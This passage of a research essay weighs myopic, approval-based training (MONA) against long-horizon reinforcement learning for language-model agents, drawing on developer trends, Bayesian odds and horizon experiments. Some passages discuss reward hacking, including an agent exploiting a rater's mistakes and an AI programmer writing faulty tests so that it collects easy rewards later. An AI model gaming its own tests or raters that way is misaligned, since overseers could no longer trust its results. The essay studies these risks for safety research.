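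The essay's other main argument is about rare rewards. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, so a large collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips. An RL agent can instead try its best guess, learn from the result and try again. AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself. But a MONA agent also acts, explores and learns from its own attempts, so the argument strongly supports RL over imitation but gives much less support to long optimization horizons over short ones.

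*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) addresses the question more directly. David Silver led the work behind AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on RL. They criticize language models for learning from short exchanges, in which the model aims only at outcomes within the current episode and carries little or nothing over to the next. They also criticize "human prejudgement", in which an expert scores an action without seeing its consequences. They think such scoring usually caps performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater undervalues.

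They propose instead an agent that learns over months or years from signals in its environment. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. Some of its steps might bring no immediate benefit, or even do short-term harm, and still contribute to a better result later. They also cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated a hundred million more through RL with a proof-checking system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

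MONA is designed so that the overseer judges an agent's actions before seeing their outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the source of MONA's safety, but Silver and Sutton would say it limits what the agent can achieve. Both could be right, and there would be a limit even if it were well above the overseer's own ability, as Lindner expects.

Silver and Sutton were also making a forecast, not reporting what developers had found. Silver has a stake in that forecast because he now leads Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build a system that learns everything from its own experience. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which announces an investment by the venture capital firm Sequoia, Huang and Lin stress that this system will have no pre-training, the initial stage in which language models learn from human text. According to the blog post *The Shape of the Ask*,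 Silver said in an April 2026 interview with WIRED that dependence on human data fundamentally limits language models. By then, developers had made much of the move to long rollouts, but with models that start from human text, so the shift only partly tests his argument.

### Too much changed at once

Another reading is that nobody can tell from the shift how much the horizon mattered, because developers changed the horizon, the type of reward and the amount of compute together. The program that Silver and Sutton recommend has the same problem, because it simultaneously gives the agent longer experience and more kinds of action, takes rewards from the environment, and lets the agent reason without being limited to human patterns.

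Long-horizon training and rewards based on real consequences don't have to go together. "Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives a user's report on whether a cake was tasty as one example of such a reward. An agent that writes a recipe and receives the taster's score learns from an actual outcome, but in a single step. Conversely, an expert could grade a year of an agent's health advice without ever checking the patient. That training would be long-horizon, but its reward would be based on the expert's prejudgement.

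Some invented numbers show why a simple before-and-after comparison is not enough. Suppose a coding model scores 40 on a benchmark after training on raters' judgments of single steps, and 60 after training on unit tests with credit over the full episode. A developer that made both changes together would see only the 20-point gain. Two more runs would complete this table:

| Source of reward | Credit for one step | Credit for the full episode |
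|---|---|---|
| Raters' judgments | 40 | 41 |
| Unit tests | 50 | 60 |

In the one-step run with unit tests, the training software would test the code after every step and credit each step only for the tests it newly passed. On these numbers, the longer horizon adds one point with raters and ten with tests, while the tests add ten points with one-step credit and 19 with full credit. The horizon has no fixed share of the 20-point gain, because each change increases the effect of the other. Such an interaction is plausible in practice, since credit over many steps also gives a model more room to exploit a rater's mistakes. If the one-step run with tests had scored 58 instead of 50, the longer horizon would have added only two points to it, but the developer would still have released the same model, having seen neither score.

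Gwern's economic argument supports this reading more than the first. If customers want systems that finish tasks, developers will train on whole tasks whether or not a long optimization horizon helps. They get the long horizon almost automatically, because algorithms like GRPO assign the final score to every token. Shortening the horizon takes extra work, usually a separate judgment of each step. A developer can therefore adopt long-horizon training without deciding that myopia is too great a disadvantage.

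The longer horizon could still account for most of the gain, even though nobody can divide the gain among its causes. R1's gains came before agents with many steps, which arrived after base models had improved and developers had more compute. This order gives a little information, but it can't replace a run that changes only the horizon.

### Only the strictest myopia lost

The remaining reading is that developers rejected only the narrow method of training each step on its immediate reward alone. That method fails even for the thermostat in the cold room, and MONA doesn't recommend it. MONA calls for good approval and allows large steps and horizons of several steps.

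In a comment under the post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah described how this might work for a computer-using agent. Instead of a single click, each step could contain perhaps a hundred small actions, and the overseer could also see the immediate result. If the agent is booking a restaurant table and the overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu link, the overseer then sees the wrong page, approves going back, and is unlikely to repeat the mistake at once. Shah expected the agent to click the wrong link sometimes but still complete tasks. He took no position on how it would compare with an agent trained on final outcomes.

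The method's developers had not made that comparison on realistic tasks either. They wrote in the same discussion that they had tried more realistic settings early in the project, but had found it very hard to make even ordinary multi-step RL work on language models. They expected this had become easier since, but the core team had moved on to other projects. Since even the people who believed most in the method had not tested it this way, other developers are unlikely to have rejected it after a fair test.

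On the other hand, the idea predates 2025. Shah traced it to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose proposals for "approval-directed agents" the MONA paper cites, and another commenter had written about essentially the same idea a couple of years before. Multi-step RL on language models has since become routine. The longer developers know about the method and have the means to test it but don't use it, the stronger the evidence against it.

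In 2022, Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* gave a more general defense of bounded horizons. They call a goal short-term if it leads to a product that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as a piece of software, a bridge design or a scientific paper. A company's strategy for the next decade is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence before the company carries it out. They expect most of AI's power to come from systems with short-term goals.

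Barak and Edelman expect superior reasoning to help an AI engineer much more than an AI chief executive, mainly because the world becomes unpredictable over long periods. A sophisticated weather model is much better than a simple one over a few days, but over longer periods both do about as well as a historical average. They expect the same of business and politics. They also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance examinations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above it, although they earned three times as much as the doctors. This is weak evidence, because the test may not measure skill at long-term planning and the high pay suggests that companies value whatever these people add.

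By this definition, nearly all the training described above was short-term, because a program or judge can grade a reproduced paper, a repository or a bug fix, even if it took six hours to produce. The shift therefore doesn't contradict Barak and Edelman. But their argument doesn't justify one-step training either, because an agent that receives full credit across a two-hour task is still pursuing a short-term goal in their sense.

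Limiting optimization to a single task keeps part of the safety benefit of myopia. For example, suppose an AI programmer writes the tests for its own work. If training maximizes reward on each task separately, the system has no incentive to write a faulty test, accept a low score for it, and collect easy rewards on later tasks. It does have that incentive when writing the tests and passing them are parts of one task with shared credit.

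One reader of the essay objected that scientists and engineers also need long-term plans. Richard Hamilton outlined a possible proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and its value was not obvious until Grigori Perelman completed it. Good software engineers think early about how a program will need to grow. A program can pass all its tests today and be very hard to extend next year, so even a product that people can grade immediately may have qualities that show only later.

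The shift is harder to reconcile with another of Barak and Edelman's claims, that the learning signal in RL may shrink exponentially as the horizon grows. They reason that if every step risks a dead end, few long attempts will reach a reward. When they wrote, RL had achieved little outside games and other simple settings, but developers have since made it work on tasks with hundreds of steps.

The arithmetic behind the claim may still explain when the shift happened. With a 5% risk of a fatal mistake at each step, an agent completes 100 steps only about 0.6% of the time. A group of 16 attempts then has about a 9% chance of including a success, and if scoring is pass or fail, a group with no successes provides no training signal under GRPO. With a 1% risk, about 37% of attempts succeed, and almost every group includes both successes and failures. Developers may have adopted long-horizon RL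 because their base models became reliable enough for it, without learning anything new about the drawbacks of myopic training.

### The inference in odds form

All three readings fit into one calculation. The shift is evidence that myopia is costly only to the extent that developers would have been less likely to make it if myopia were cheap. In the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds after the shift = odds before × P(shift if myopia is costly) / P(shift if it is cheap)

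Suppose developers would have shifted with probability 0.9 if myopic training had large drawbacks and 0.1 if the drawbacks were small. The likelihood ratio is then 9, and someone who began with even odds should become 90% confident that the drawbacks are large. If checkable rewards, more compute and customer demand would have led to the shift with probability 0.6 even if the drawbacks were small, the ratio is only 1.5, and the same person should end at 60%. The numbers are illustrative, but most of the dispute between the first two readings is about how likely the shift would have been if the drawbacks were small.

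| Confidence before the shift that myopia is costly | After, if a shift under cheap myopia had probability 0.1 | After, if it had probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 33% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% |
| 75% | 96% | 82% |

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so 0.3 and 0.2 have the same effect as 0.9 and 0.6. Five developers built the seven systems described above, but their decisions weren't independent, because rivals watch each other. Five independent decisions, each with a ratio of 1.5, would give a combined ratio of about 7.6, enough to turn even odds into 88%. The real figure should be lower.

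The third reading requires splitting "costly" into two hypotheses. Myopic training could be costly even with good approval, or costly only without it. It could also not be costly in either case. Suppose someone gives each of these three possibilities a probability of one third. If developers barely tested approval, they would have shifted with probability 0.9 under either of the costly hypotheses, compared with 0.6 if myopic training is not costly. After the shift, the probabilities are 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%. Confidence that strict one-step training is costly rises from 67% to 75%, but confidence that good approval can't fix the problem rises only from 33% to 37.5%.

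If developers had tested approval thoroughly, they would have been less likely to shift if approval worked. When the probability of a shift in that case is lowered from 0.9 to 0.6, confidence that approval doesn't help enough rises to 43%. Even then, the shift alone would be modest evidence against MONA.

### What the disagreement depends on

The best evidence would come from training comparisons that change only the optimization horizon, because they measure the cost of myopic training directly. With enough good comparisons, there would be little need to interpret developers' behavior. People could still disagree about whether results from small models and two-step tasks apply to agents that take hundreds of steps.

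How we divide our confidence between the two hypotheses on which myopic training hurts performance should depend on how well the short-horizon substitutes work. If overseer approval, larger steps or a better base model can provide the foresight that a model would otherwise learn from later rewards, then developers gave up more safety than they needed to. If the substitutes fail on plans that no overseer can foresee, then Silver and Sutton are right that judging actions before seeing their consequences seriously limits agents.

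If long horizons had no real advantage over short ones, the probability that developers would still have shifted to them depends on how strong the other causes were. Someone who puts this probability at 0.1 has to believe that developers would probably have kept to short horizons. This is hard to believe if training on whole tasks was the easiest way to use unit tests and to build the agents that customers wanted.

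Both probabilities depend on how reliably developers judge the cost. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer knows the true cost and behaves according to the original 0.9 and 0.1. Otherwise it follows habit or its rivals, and shifts with probability 0.8 whatever the cost. The two probabilities become 0.85 and 0.45, and even odds rise to about 65% instead of 90%. Shah's remark about the competence of AGI labs is a reason to move the two probabilities closer together. But his other remark, that MONA had little to offer at the time, applies even to a perfectly competent developer.

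Finally, the result depends on what the scores measure. If some of the extra points under ordinary RL come from exploiting the scorer, myopic training could lower benchmark scores without making the agent less useful.

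## Experiments that change only the training horizon

Few researchers have trained the same language model with different optimization horizons while keeping everything else equal. Most studies that compare horizons vary the episode length instead.

Suppose a web agent gets a single reward at the end of each attempt, and a developer cuts its limit from 20 actions to five. Under either limit, the final reward reinforces every action that led to it. But under the shorter limit, the agent can't finish tasks that need more than five actions, so it never learns from them. It could end up much worse even if assigning credit to much earlier actions had no value. These experiments test whether long rollouts produce better agents, which is part of the case for the shift to long-horizon training, but they can't isolate the effect of myopia.

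### Limits on the number of actions

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to operate websites with limits of 5, 10 and 20 actions. They used 750 tasks for training and 62 for testing, all from WebArena, a set of simulated sites that includes a shop, a forum and a content-management system. Their algorithm throws away failed attempts and makes every action in a successful attempt more likely.

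The agent with the five-action limit learned fastest, but then it overfitted and got worse with more training. In tests, where it could act for much longer, it often stopped too early. The agent with the 20-action limit learned slowly. Shen and colleagues read its attempts and found that it had at first learned to associate high reward with going back a page or trying random links. It recovered after several rounds of training. Long-limit agents did best on the content-management system, where tasks require exploration. On the forum, the limit made little difference.

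The three agents had the same training settings but different amounts of data. A typical WebArena task takes about six actions, so a five-action limit excludes many tasks, and the successes that remain are short. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves significantly less training data. The overfitting may therefore come from this shortage, which a developer could fix by collecting more short successes.

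In a larger experiment, Shen and colleagues compared fixed limits of 10 and 30 actions with a curriculum that raised the limit from 10 to 30 in stages. Each update used 512 successful attempts, so a higher limit no longer gave the agents more successes to learn from. The researchers trained one set of agents for WebArena and another for WebVoyager, which uses real websites.

| Training | WebVoyager success | WebArena success |
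|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed limit of 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed limit of 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

On real websites, training with the fixed 30-action limit was worse than no training. The agent drifted into aimless exploration and took more and more actions. The curriculum ended at the same limit and scored almost 20 points higher, so the order of training mattered more than the final length. Another model graded the training attempts and agreed with WebArena's own grading 88.9% of the time in a check. When such a grader accepts a bad attempt, training reinforces every action in it, so the mistake does more harm in a long attempt.

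The curriculum didn't help on every site. On the recipe site Allrecipes, its success rate was 57.1%, compared with 25.7% for the fixed limit of 10. On Amazon, its success rate was 48.3%, compared with 74.1% for the fixed limit, and the gap on GitHub was similar. Shen and colleagues found that the curriculum agent sometimes went to a search engine when the site's own filters would have been enough. WebVoyager has only about 33 tasks per site, so these figures are rough, but they are consistent with the idea that exploration helps on some sites and distracts the agent on others.

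In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between two benchmarks. In AppWorld, an agent must coordinate nine simulated everyday apps, such as email and payments, through 457 functions. The multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests shorter series of function calls. Zhang and colleagues trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with GRPO and gave no reward to attempts that reached their limit unfinished.

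| Training | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.08% | 18.00% | 30.12% | 41.62% |
| Fixed limit of 15 steps | 21.49% | 56.57% | 66.87% | 68.80% |
| Fixed limit of 50 steps | 31.14% | 65.78% | 60.37% | 64.12% |
| Adaptive limit | 39.47% | 77.85% | 71.62% | 73.62% |

Increasing the limit from 15 to 50 raised scores on AppWorld by more than nine points at both model sizes, but lowered them by about five to seven points on BFCL, where the smaller model's training became unstable. Every run had 200 updates with the same batch size, so runs with longer attempts used more compute. The extra compute may account for some of the gain on AppWorld, but it makes the drop on BFCL more striking.

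Zhang and colleagues also trained the 7B model at fixed limits from 10 to 80 steps. On AppWorld, the score from the best of eight attempts rose from about 17% at a limit of 10 to about 60% at 30, then stayed level up to 60. On BFCL, the same score was level between 20 and 50, even though they report instability at 50. The BFCL results are therefore clearer evidence that longer limits didn't help than that they did harm. They also say that both benchmarks cap attempts at 50 steps. If the cap applied to these runs, the limits of 60 and 80 were in effect limits of 50.

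Their adaptive method adjusts the step limit based on how long recent successful attempts took. After each update, it finds the number of steps within which 90% of those attempts finished, adds ten, and moves the limit a tenth of the way toward the total. The limit settled inside the plateau whether it started at 10 steps or 50, and the method had the best average score in all four comparisons. The right length for an attempt therefore seems to depend on the task and on what the agent can already do. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar result from AgentGym-RL, where training that began with a large number of turns quickly collapsed.

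### A smaller context for search agents

A rollout can also end because the model runs out of context. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer difficult questions with a search engine that often misses the relevant page unless the query uses the right words. They compared context budgets of 128K and 64K tokens. With both budgets, the model kept all its own reasoning but only the five most recent tool results.

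| | Untrained | Trained with 64K | Trained with 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBench accuracy | 51.1% | 22.8% | 59.8% |
| WebWalkerQA accuracy | 32.0% | 15.6% | 35.9% |
| BrowseComp-ZH accuracy | 36.4% | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Attempts with a valid answer | 87.60% | 66.97% | 99.88% |

An agent that runs out of context before it answers gets the question wrong however well it was searching, so part of the damage is mere truncation. A rough calculation can limit how much. If the 64K model had been as accurate as the 128K model whenever it gave a valid answer, it would have scored about 40% on XBench. Missing answers would then explain about 20 of the 37 points it lost, and about half the loss on the other two benchmarks. The true share is probably smaller, because questions that exhaust the budget tend to be hard, and the 128K model would have missed many of them too. (This assumes that the share of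 valid answers was similar on all three benchmarks.)

When the 64K model answered an XBench question, it was right about 34% of the time, compared with 60% for the 128K model. It also did far worse than it had before training. The shorter budget must therefore have done harm during training as well. Nong and colleagues report that attempts kept hitting the limit, after which the model wrote less and used its tools less. Its reward and its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, both fell almost to zero. An attempt cut off before an answer earns no reward for accuracy, so a model whose attempts are nearly all cut off has few successes to learn from.

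It is surprising that the limit mattered so much, because in tests the 128K model's final context averaged about 19,300 tokens and 95% of its contexts were below about 28,300, well within 64K. Perhaps the budget also counts the tool results that the software has removed, which would make the full record nearly five times as long, or perhaps the early, less efficient model used much more space. Either way, the experiment shows that a search agent needs enough room to finish. It doesn't show whether the agent also needed credit from distant rewards, because in both versions the final score reinforced the whole attempt.

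### Chains of school math problems

In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) controlled task length more precisely by joining short problems into long ones. They took word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and used the answer to each as a number in the next. In one chain, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, which makes $10. A wallet costs ten times this amount, and its buyer still needs $5 after some gifts. That 5 is then the number of pages in each letter a man writes to two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. The model receives all three problems together and, during training, gets a reward only if the last answer is right.

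The main experiment trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct with a variant of GRPO for 200 updates on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. Three baselines used the same amount of compute as this curriculum but trained only on single problems, only on chains of five, or on a random mix of all lengths.

| Training | 1 problem | Chain of 2 | Chain of 3 | Chain of 4 | Chain of 5 |
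|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.79% | 35.06% | 20.07% | 6.70% | 3.57% |
| Single problems only | 86.80% | 37.14% | 21.43% | 6.70% | 3.87% |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.80% | 12.66% | 2.04% | 0.54% | 0.00% |
| Chains of 5 only | 82.71% | 43.36% | 20.41% | 3.22% | 1.49% |
| Curriculum from 1 to 5 | 85.97% | 58.51% | 36.39% | 18.77% | 9.82% |

Training on single problems produced the best accuracy on single problems but almost no improvement on chains. If mistakes were independent, a model that solves 86.80% of single problems would solve about 75% of chains of two and 49% of chains of five. The model trained on single problems solved 37% and 4%. This is evidence against the common argument that long tasks are just many short ones, so a model that makes fewer mistakes per step will automatically manage longer tasks.

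Motwani and colleagues explain the gap with a second kind of reliability. If s_j is the probability that the work is still correct after problem j, then

s_j = p · σ_j · s_(j−1)

Here p is the accuracy on a single problem, and σ_j is the extra reliability needed at position j, for example to keep track of earlier answers and put them in the right place. By definition, σ_1 is 1. The table implies that σ_2 was about 0.51 before training, 0.49 after training on single problems, and 0.79 after the curriculum. Nearly all of the curriculum's improvement on chains of two therefore came from σ_2, which training on single problems did not improve.

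Some of what σ measures may have little to do with length. Inserting one answer into the next problem changes that problem's numbers and can make its arithmetic more awkward. The model also has to follow references such as "Answer #2", which single problems never contain. A model could learn to handle both from chains of two problems without getting better at long tasks in general.

Results on other tests make it unlikely that the model learned only the format. The curriculum raised the score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 64.2% to 69.2%, and on the 2024 AIME, a hard high-school competition, from 5.10% to 10.52%. Ordinary RL on GSM8K reached 66.2% and 6.88%. On propositional logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 22.9% to 47.1% with the curriculum and fell to 12.4% with ordinary RL. Scores on geometry and on a simulation game declined slightly. The ordinary RL model in these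 tests seems to be the one that had only 200 updates, a fifth of the curriculum's total, so the extra training may have contributed to the curriculum's lead. The 2024 AIME has only 30 questions, so the doubled score is a gain of between one and two questions on average.

Motwani and colleagues also tested whether the curriculum taught the model anything new or only made it more consistent. A model that can already solve a problem occasionally will get it right given enough attempts, so they allowed up to 128 attempts at chains of length six, seven and eight, which were longer than any in training. As attempts increased, the model trained by ordinary RL converged to the untrained model's success rate, while the curriculum model stayed well above both.

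Training only on chains of five, the longest problems used, made the model worse at them. Before training, it solved 3.57% of them. If every problem were equally hard, a group of 16 attempts would include a success only about 44% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from groups without one. After training on chains of up to four, the model solved 9.23% of chains of five, which under the same assumption raises the share of groups with a success to 79%. The curriculum works because each stage enables the model to solve some of the next stage's problems, and it can learn from those successes.

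Motwani and colleagues prove this for a simplified model. The strength of the training signal relative to its noise is proportional to the number of attempts multiplied by the probability of success. That probability shrinks exponentially as tasks get longer, so training directly on the full length takes exponentially more attempts. With a curriculum in which the model masters each length before moving to the next, the number of attempts needed for each update grows only in proportion to length. The proof assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier steps and that the extra skill needed at each position has its own parameters, which is not how language models work.

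Lack of signal doesn't explain every failure in the table. The model trained on a random mix fell from 35.06% to 12.66% on chains of two, although such chains made up a fifth of its training data. Training on groups in which every attempt fails should leave a model roughly unchanged, so something else must have gone wrong, perhaps instability. The main comparison also uses only one small model, though Motwani and colleagues report improvements with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a small Llama model from Meta.

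This experiment controls length but hardly tests myopia. Each chain is a single reply with a single reward, so every version of the training is formally one-step by Farquhar and colleagues' definition. Even if each problem in the chain counted as a step, present and future reward would not conflict, because the best move at every step is to answer correctly. A program that checked each answer as it came could train the model without passing any credit backward. According to the theorem, rewarding each step would reduce the number of attempts needed as much as the curriculum does, although this result applies to a version in which later rewards still count toward earlier steps.

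### Changing how far credit reaches

Stricter tests have to keep the rollouts unchanged and vary which later rewards reinforce a step. GRPO, the algorithm behind many of these results, makes this hard. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) point out in *GEM* that applying GRPO to a whole interaction fixes the discount factor γ at 1. They instead used REINFORCE, an older algorithm that computes a separate return for each turn, and normalized these returns across the batch, which let them vary γ while keeping everything else the same.

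In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, with a hint after each guess that the number was higher or lower. Smaller values of the discount factor γ led to fewer turns and moved the agent toward binary search, in which each guess halves the remaining range.

Discounting works here mainly as a penalty for delay, although the result looks like a benefit of a shorter horizon. Suppose the only reward is one point for the right guess. With γ = 1, the first guess gets the same credit whether the model finds the number on turn six or turn ten. With γ = 0.9, it gets credit of 0.59 if the game ends on turn six and 0.39 if it ends on turn ten, so training favors guesses that shorten the game. A developer could get a similar effect by keeping γ at 1 and subtracting a small amount of reward for each turn.

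Under the same scoring, the benefit could not continue down to γ = 0. Every number still in range is equally likely to be right on the next guess, so a fully myopic agent would learn to stay in range but would have no reason to prefer the middle. It might guess at random within the range, which takes about 6.2 turns on average, or count up from 1, which takes 25.5. Perfect binary search takes about 4.9. An overseer who knows binary search could remove this disadvantage by approving of guesses near the middle, as MONA proposes. The game is an easy case for approval because the best plan is well known.

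Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, came closer to a strict test. They trained a Qwen2.5-14B model to write notes for a second model, which plays a series of games against one opponent and doesn't change during training. After each game, the note-writer reads what happened and revises its notes, and the player uses them in the next game. The notes may be up to 512 tokens long in the tests. Their standard method rewards each set of notes only for the result of the next game. This is myopic training if a step consists of writing the notes and playing one game.

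They compared it with cumulative reward, in which each set of notes gets credit for all the later games in the rollout. The game was limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, and the score was the average chips won per game over five games.

| Training of the note-writer | Average chips per game |
|---|---|
| No notes | −1.36 |
| Cumulative reward | 0.61 |
| Reward from the next game only | 2.03 |

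The myopic version won by 1.42 chips per game. Training with cumulative reward often collapsed after a number of updates. Cai and colleagues blame randomness in the later games, which they think pushed the model toward generic advice that ignored the opponent. If they used their default rollouts of three games, each rollout had only two sets of notes, and cumulative reward only gave the first set credit for one more game. It would be surprising if such a small extension did so much damage, and better tuning might have prevented the collapse.

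The task also suits myopic training. Notes that correctly describe an opponent help in the next game and usually in later ones, so immediate reward predicts long-term value well. This would not hold if the best notes included a plan to lose a few chips on purpose to learn how the opponent responds to a bluff. Training on the next game would penalize those notes for the lost chips and give them no credit for the information.

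In a separate comparison, Cai and colleagues varied the episode length but still credited each set of notes only with the next game. Over ten consecutive games, a note-writer trained on five-turn rollouts did better than one trained on two-turn rollouts, and its lead grew as the games went on. They present this as evidence that long-horizon training matters, but the gain came from longer episodes with an optimization horizon of one step.

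The likely reason is that longer rollouts give the model practice at revising its notes. If a turn is one game, a two-turn rollout has room for one set of notes, written from scratch after the first game. A five-turn rollout has room for four, and the last three revise earlier notes using new evidence, as the model must do during ten games. Four sets of notes also provide more training data than one, which may account for part of the difference.

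Developers who lengthened their rollouts may have benefited in the same way. A coding agent trained in two-hour episodes encounters half-finished programs, failed approaches and its own old mistakes, which never appear in five-minute episodes. It could learn to handle these situations even if training rewarded each action only for its immediate effect. Developers could then get some of the gain from longer rollouts while keeping training myopic.

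### When distant rewards are worth the noise

Cai and colleagues attribute the poker result to a problem that occurs more generally. When training credits an action with everything that happens afterward, the credit includes the effects of later choices and of chance. If each later step adds independent noise of the same size, the variance of the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. Whether this matters depends on whether the action's own effect also grows.

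For example, suppose better notes add 0.5 chips to a game whose result varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5. A researcher wants to know how many rollouts with each set of notes it takes before the expected difference is twice its standard error:

| What the credit covers | Expected advantage | Standard deviation | Rollouts needed with each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next game | 0.5 | 5 | 800 |
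| Four games, if the notes help only in the first | 0.5 | 10 | 3,200 |
| Four games, if the notes help equally in all four | 2.0 | 10 | 200 |

Counting four games instead of one means learning needs four times as many samples if the benefit disappears after one game, but only a quarter as many if it lasts, because the advantage then grows faster than the noise. In the poker experiment, the model rewrote its notes after every game, so the influence of any one set probably faded quickly. If the effect had been permanent, the result might have been the opposite.

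The same distinction may explain much of the disagreement about long-horizon training for agents. Training on a final score gives the same credit to steps with very different effects. A decision about how to organize a program affects hundreds of later steps and may have benefits that aren't visible at the time, but it gets the same credit as a typo that has almost no effect because the agent fixes it on the next step. The typo's credit should average out over enough rollouts, since failed attempts contain similar typos, but the number of rollouts needed can be very large. Shen and colleagues' agent went through this averaging process when it first learned to click random links and then stopped.

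Their algorithm is especially prone to this because it discards failures, so it cannot learn that random links are equally common in them. GRPO keeps the failures but still gives every turn the same credit. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GRPO did reasonably well on single-turn puzzles but fell behind on number guessing and Sudoku, where rewards can arrive at each turn. One weakness of GRPO is that it credits a turn with earlier rewards, which that turn could not have caused. The return in REINFORCE counts only rewards from the current turn onward, which removes some of the noise without shortening the horizon.

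Proximal policy optimization uses a second network, called a critic, to credit each action with the change in predicted reward. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a version that does this for each turn scored best on the hardest Sudoku tasks but did poorly on Minesweeper, probably because the critic was inaccurate. Like a MONA overseer, a critic estimates what an action is worth before the outcome arrives. But a critic learns its estimates from actual outcomes, so it still passes credit from distant rewards to the agent, including credit for plans that no person would have approved.

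These results make it hard to judge myopic training by whether a long-horizon run succeeds or fails. A run can fail because success is too rare at the start, as with chains of five, or because the extra steps add noise but no new successes, as may have happened on BFCL. It can succeed because the longer horizon gives the agent enough steps to finish, as on AppWorld. Only the poker experiment directly compared one-step credit with longer credit, and long-term planning seems to matter little in that task. Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon, but in small environments designed to make reward hacking possible. A more informative test would give a coding agent hours-long rollouts in every arm and compare credit from the final result with credit from an overseer's approval of each step. The tasks would be ones where early design decisions determine whether the program works at the end.

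## Long-task ability from short-horizon training

If some models can handle long tasks after training only on short ones, the growth in task horizons since 2024 is weaker evidence that developers needed to credit actions for distant rewards.

### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for H, the number of steps at which the model's success rate falls to s:

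H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at an 80% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Once step accuracy is high, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can finish. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% would barely change the score on a single-step test, but it would double the number of steps the model can complete. Task length can therefore grow exponentially while step accuracy improves by less and less. Under this model of errors, the rise in METR's task horizon from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 requires about 81% fewer fatal errors per minute of work. Anything that makes single steps more reliable could achieve this, including better pre-training or myopic RL.

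However, the formula doesn't show how a developer can raise p, and some steps are harder to improve with immediate feedback than others. A programming task might have 95 routine steps, each done correctly 99.9% of the time, and five design decisions, each right 80% of the time. The model would finish about 30% of such tasks. Perfecting the routine steps would raise this only to 33%, whereas getting each design decision right 95% of the time would raise it to 70%. If nobody can tell a good design decision from a bad one until much later, credit from later rewards may be the most practical way to improve those decisions. The compounding argument is strongest where a model fails through many small mistakes that are easy to recognize at the time.

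### Whether the risk stays constant

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it has not already failed, it has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task. Minutes here measure the time a person would need, not the agent's running time. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% task horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

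If this hypothesis is correct, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of the length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the 80% horizons were only between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizons. Agents fail on short tasks more often than a constant hazard fitted to the 50% point would predict, and their success then declines more slowly as tasks get longer.

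Later analyses used a more flexible curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^κ), where S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, and c sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when κ = 1 and declines when κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that these analyses put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for state-of-the-art models and at about 0.37 for people. METR's ratio of four to six corresponds to a κ between about 0.63 and 0.82, which is within the range for models. Ord dropped his original hypothesis in 2026 and concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on.

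The paper argues that the curves cannot support this conclusion either, because METR measures different tasks at different lengths. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 100 minutes on the other half. It succeeds on about 72% of ten-minute tasks and 56% of twenty-minute tasks, so the risk of failure appears to fall from 28% in the first ten minutes to 22% in the second. Between 100 and 110 minutes the apparent risk is only 7%. The risk never declines within any task, but it appears to because almost all the remaining successes at that length come from the easier kind. The paper recommends running the same agent on the same task many times instead.

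For training, the important risk is the risk of failure at each step within a task. If it stays constant, practice on short tasks covers everything a long task requires. If it rises because later stages need skills that the early ones don't, a model trained only on short tasks will do worse on long tasks than expected from its step accuracy. Motwani and colleagues' results suggest such a rise, since training on single math problems hardly improved accuracy on chains of them.

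### Errors that lead to more errors

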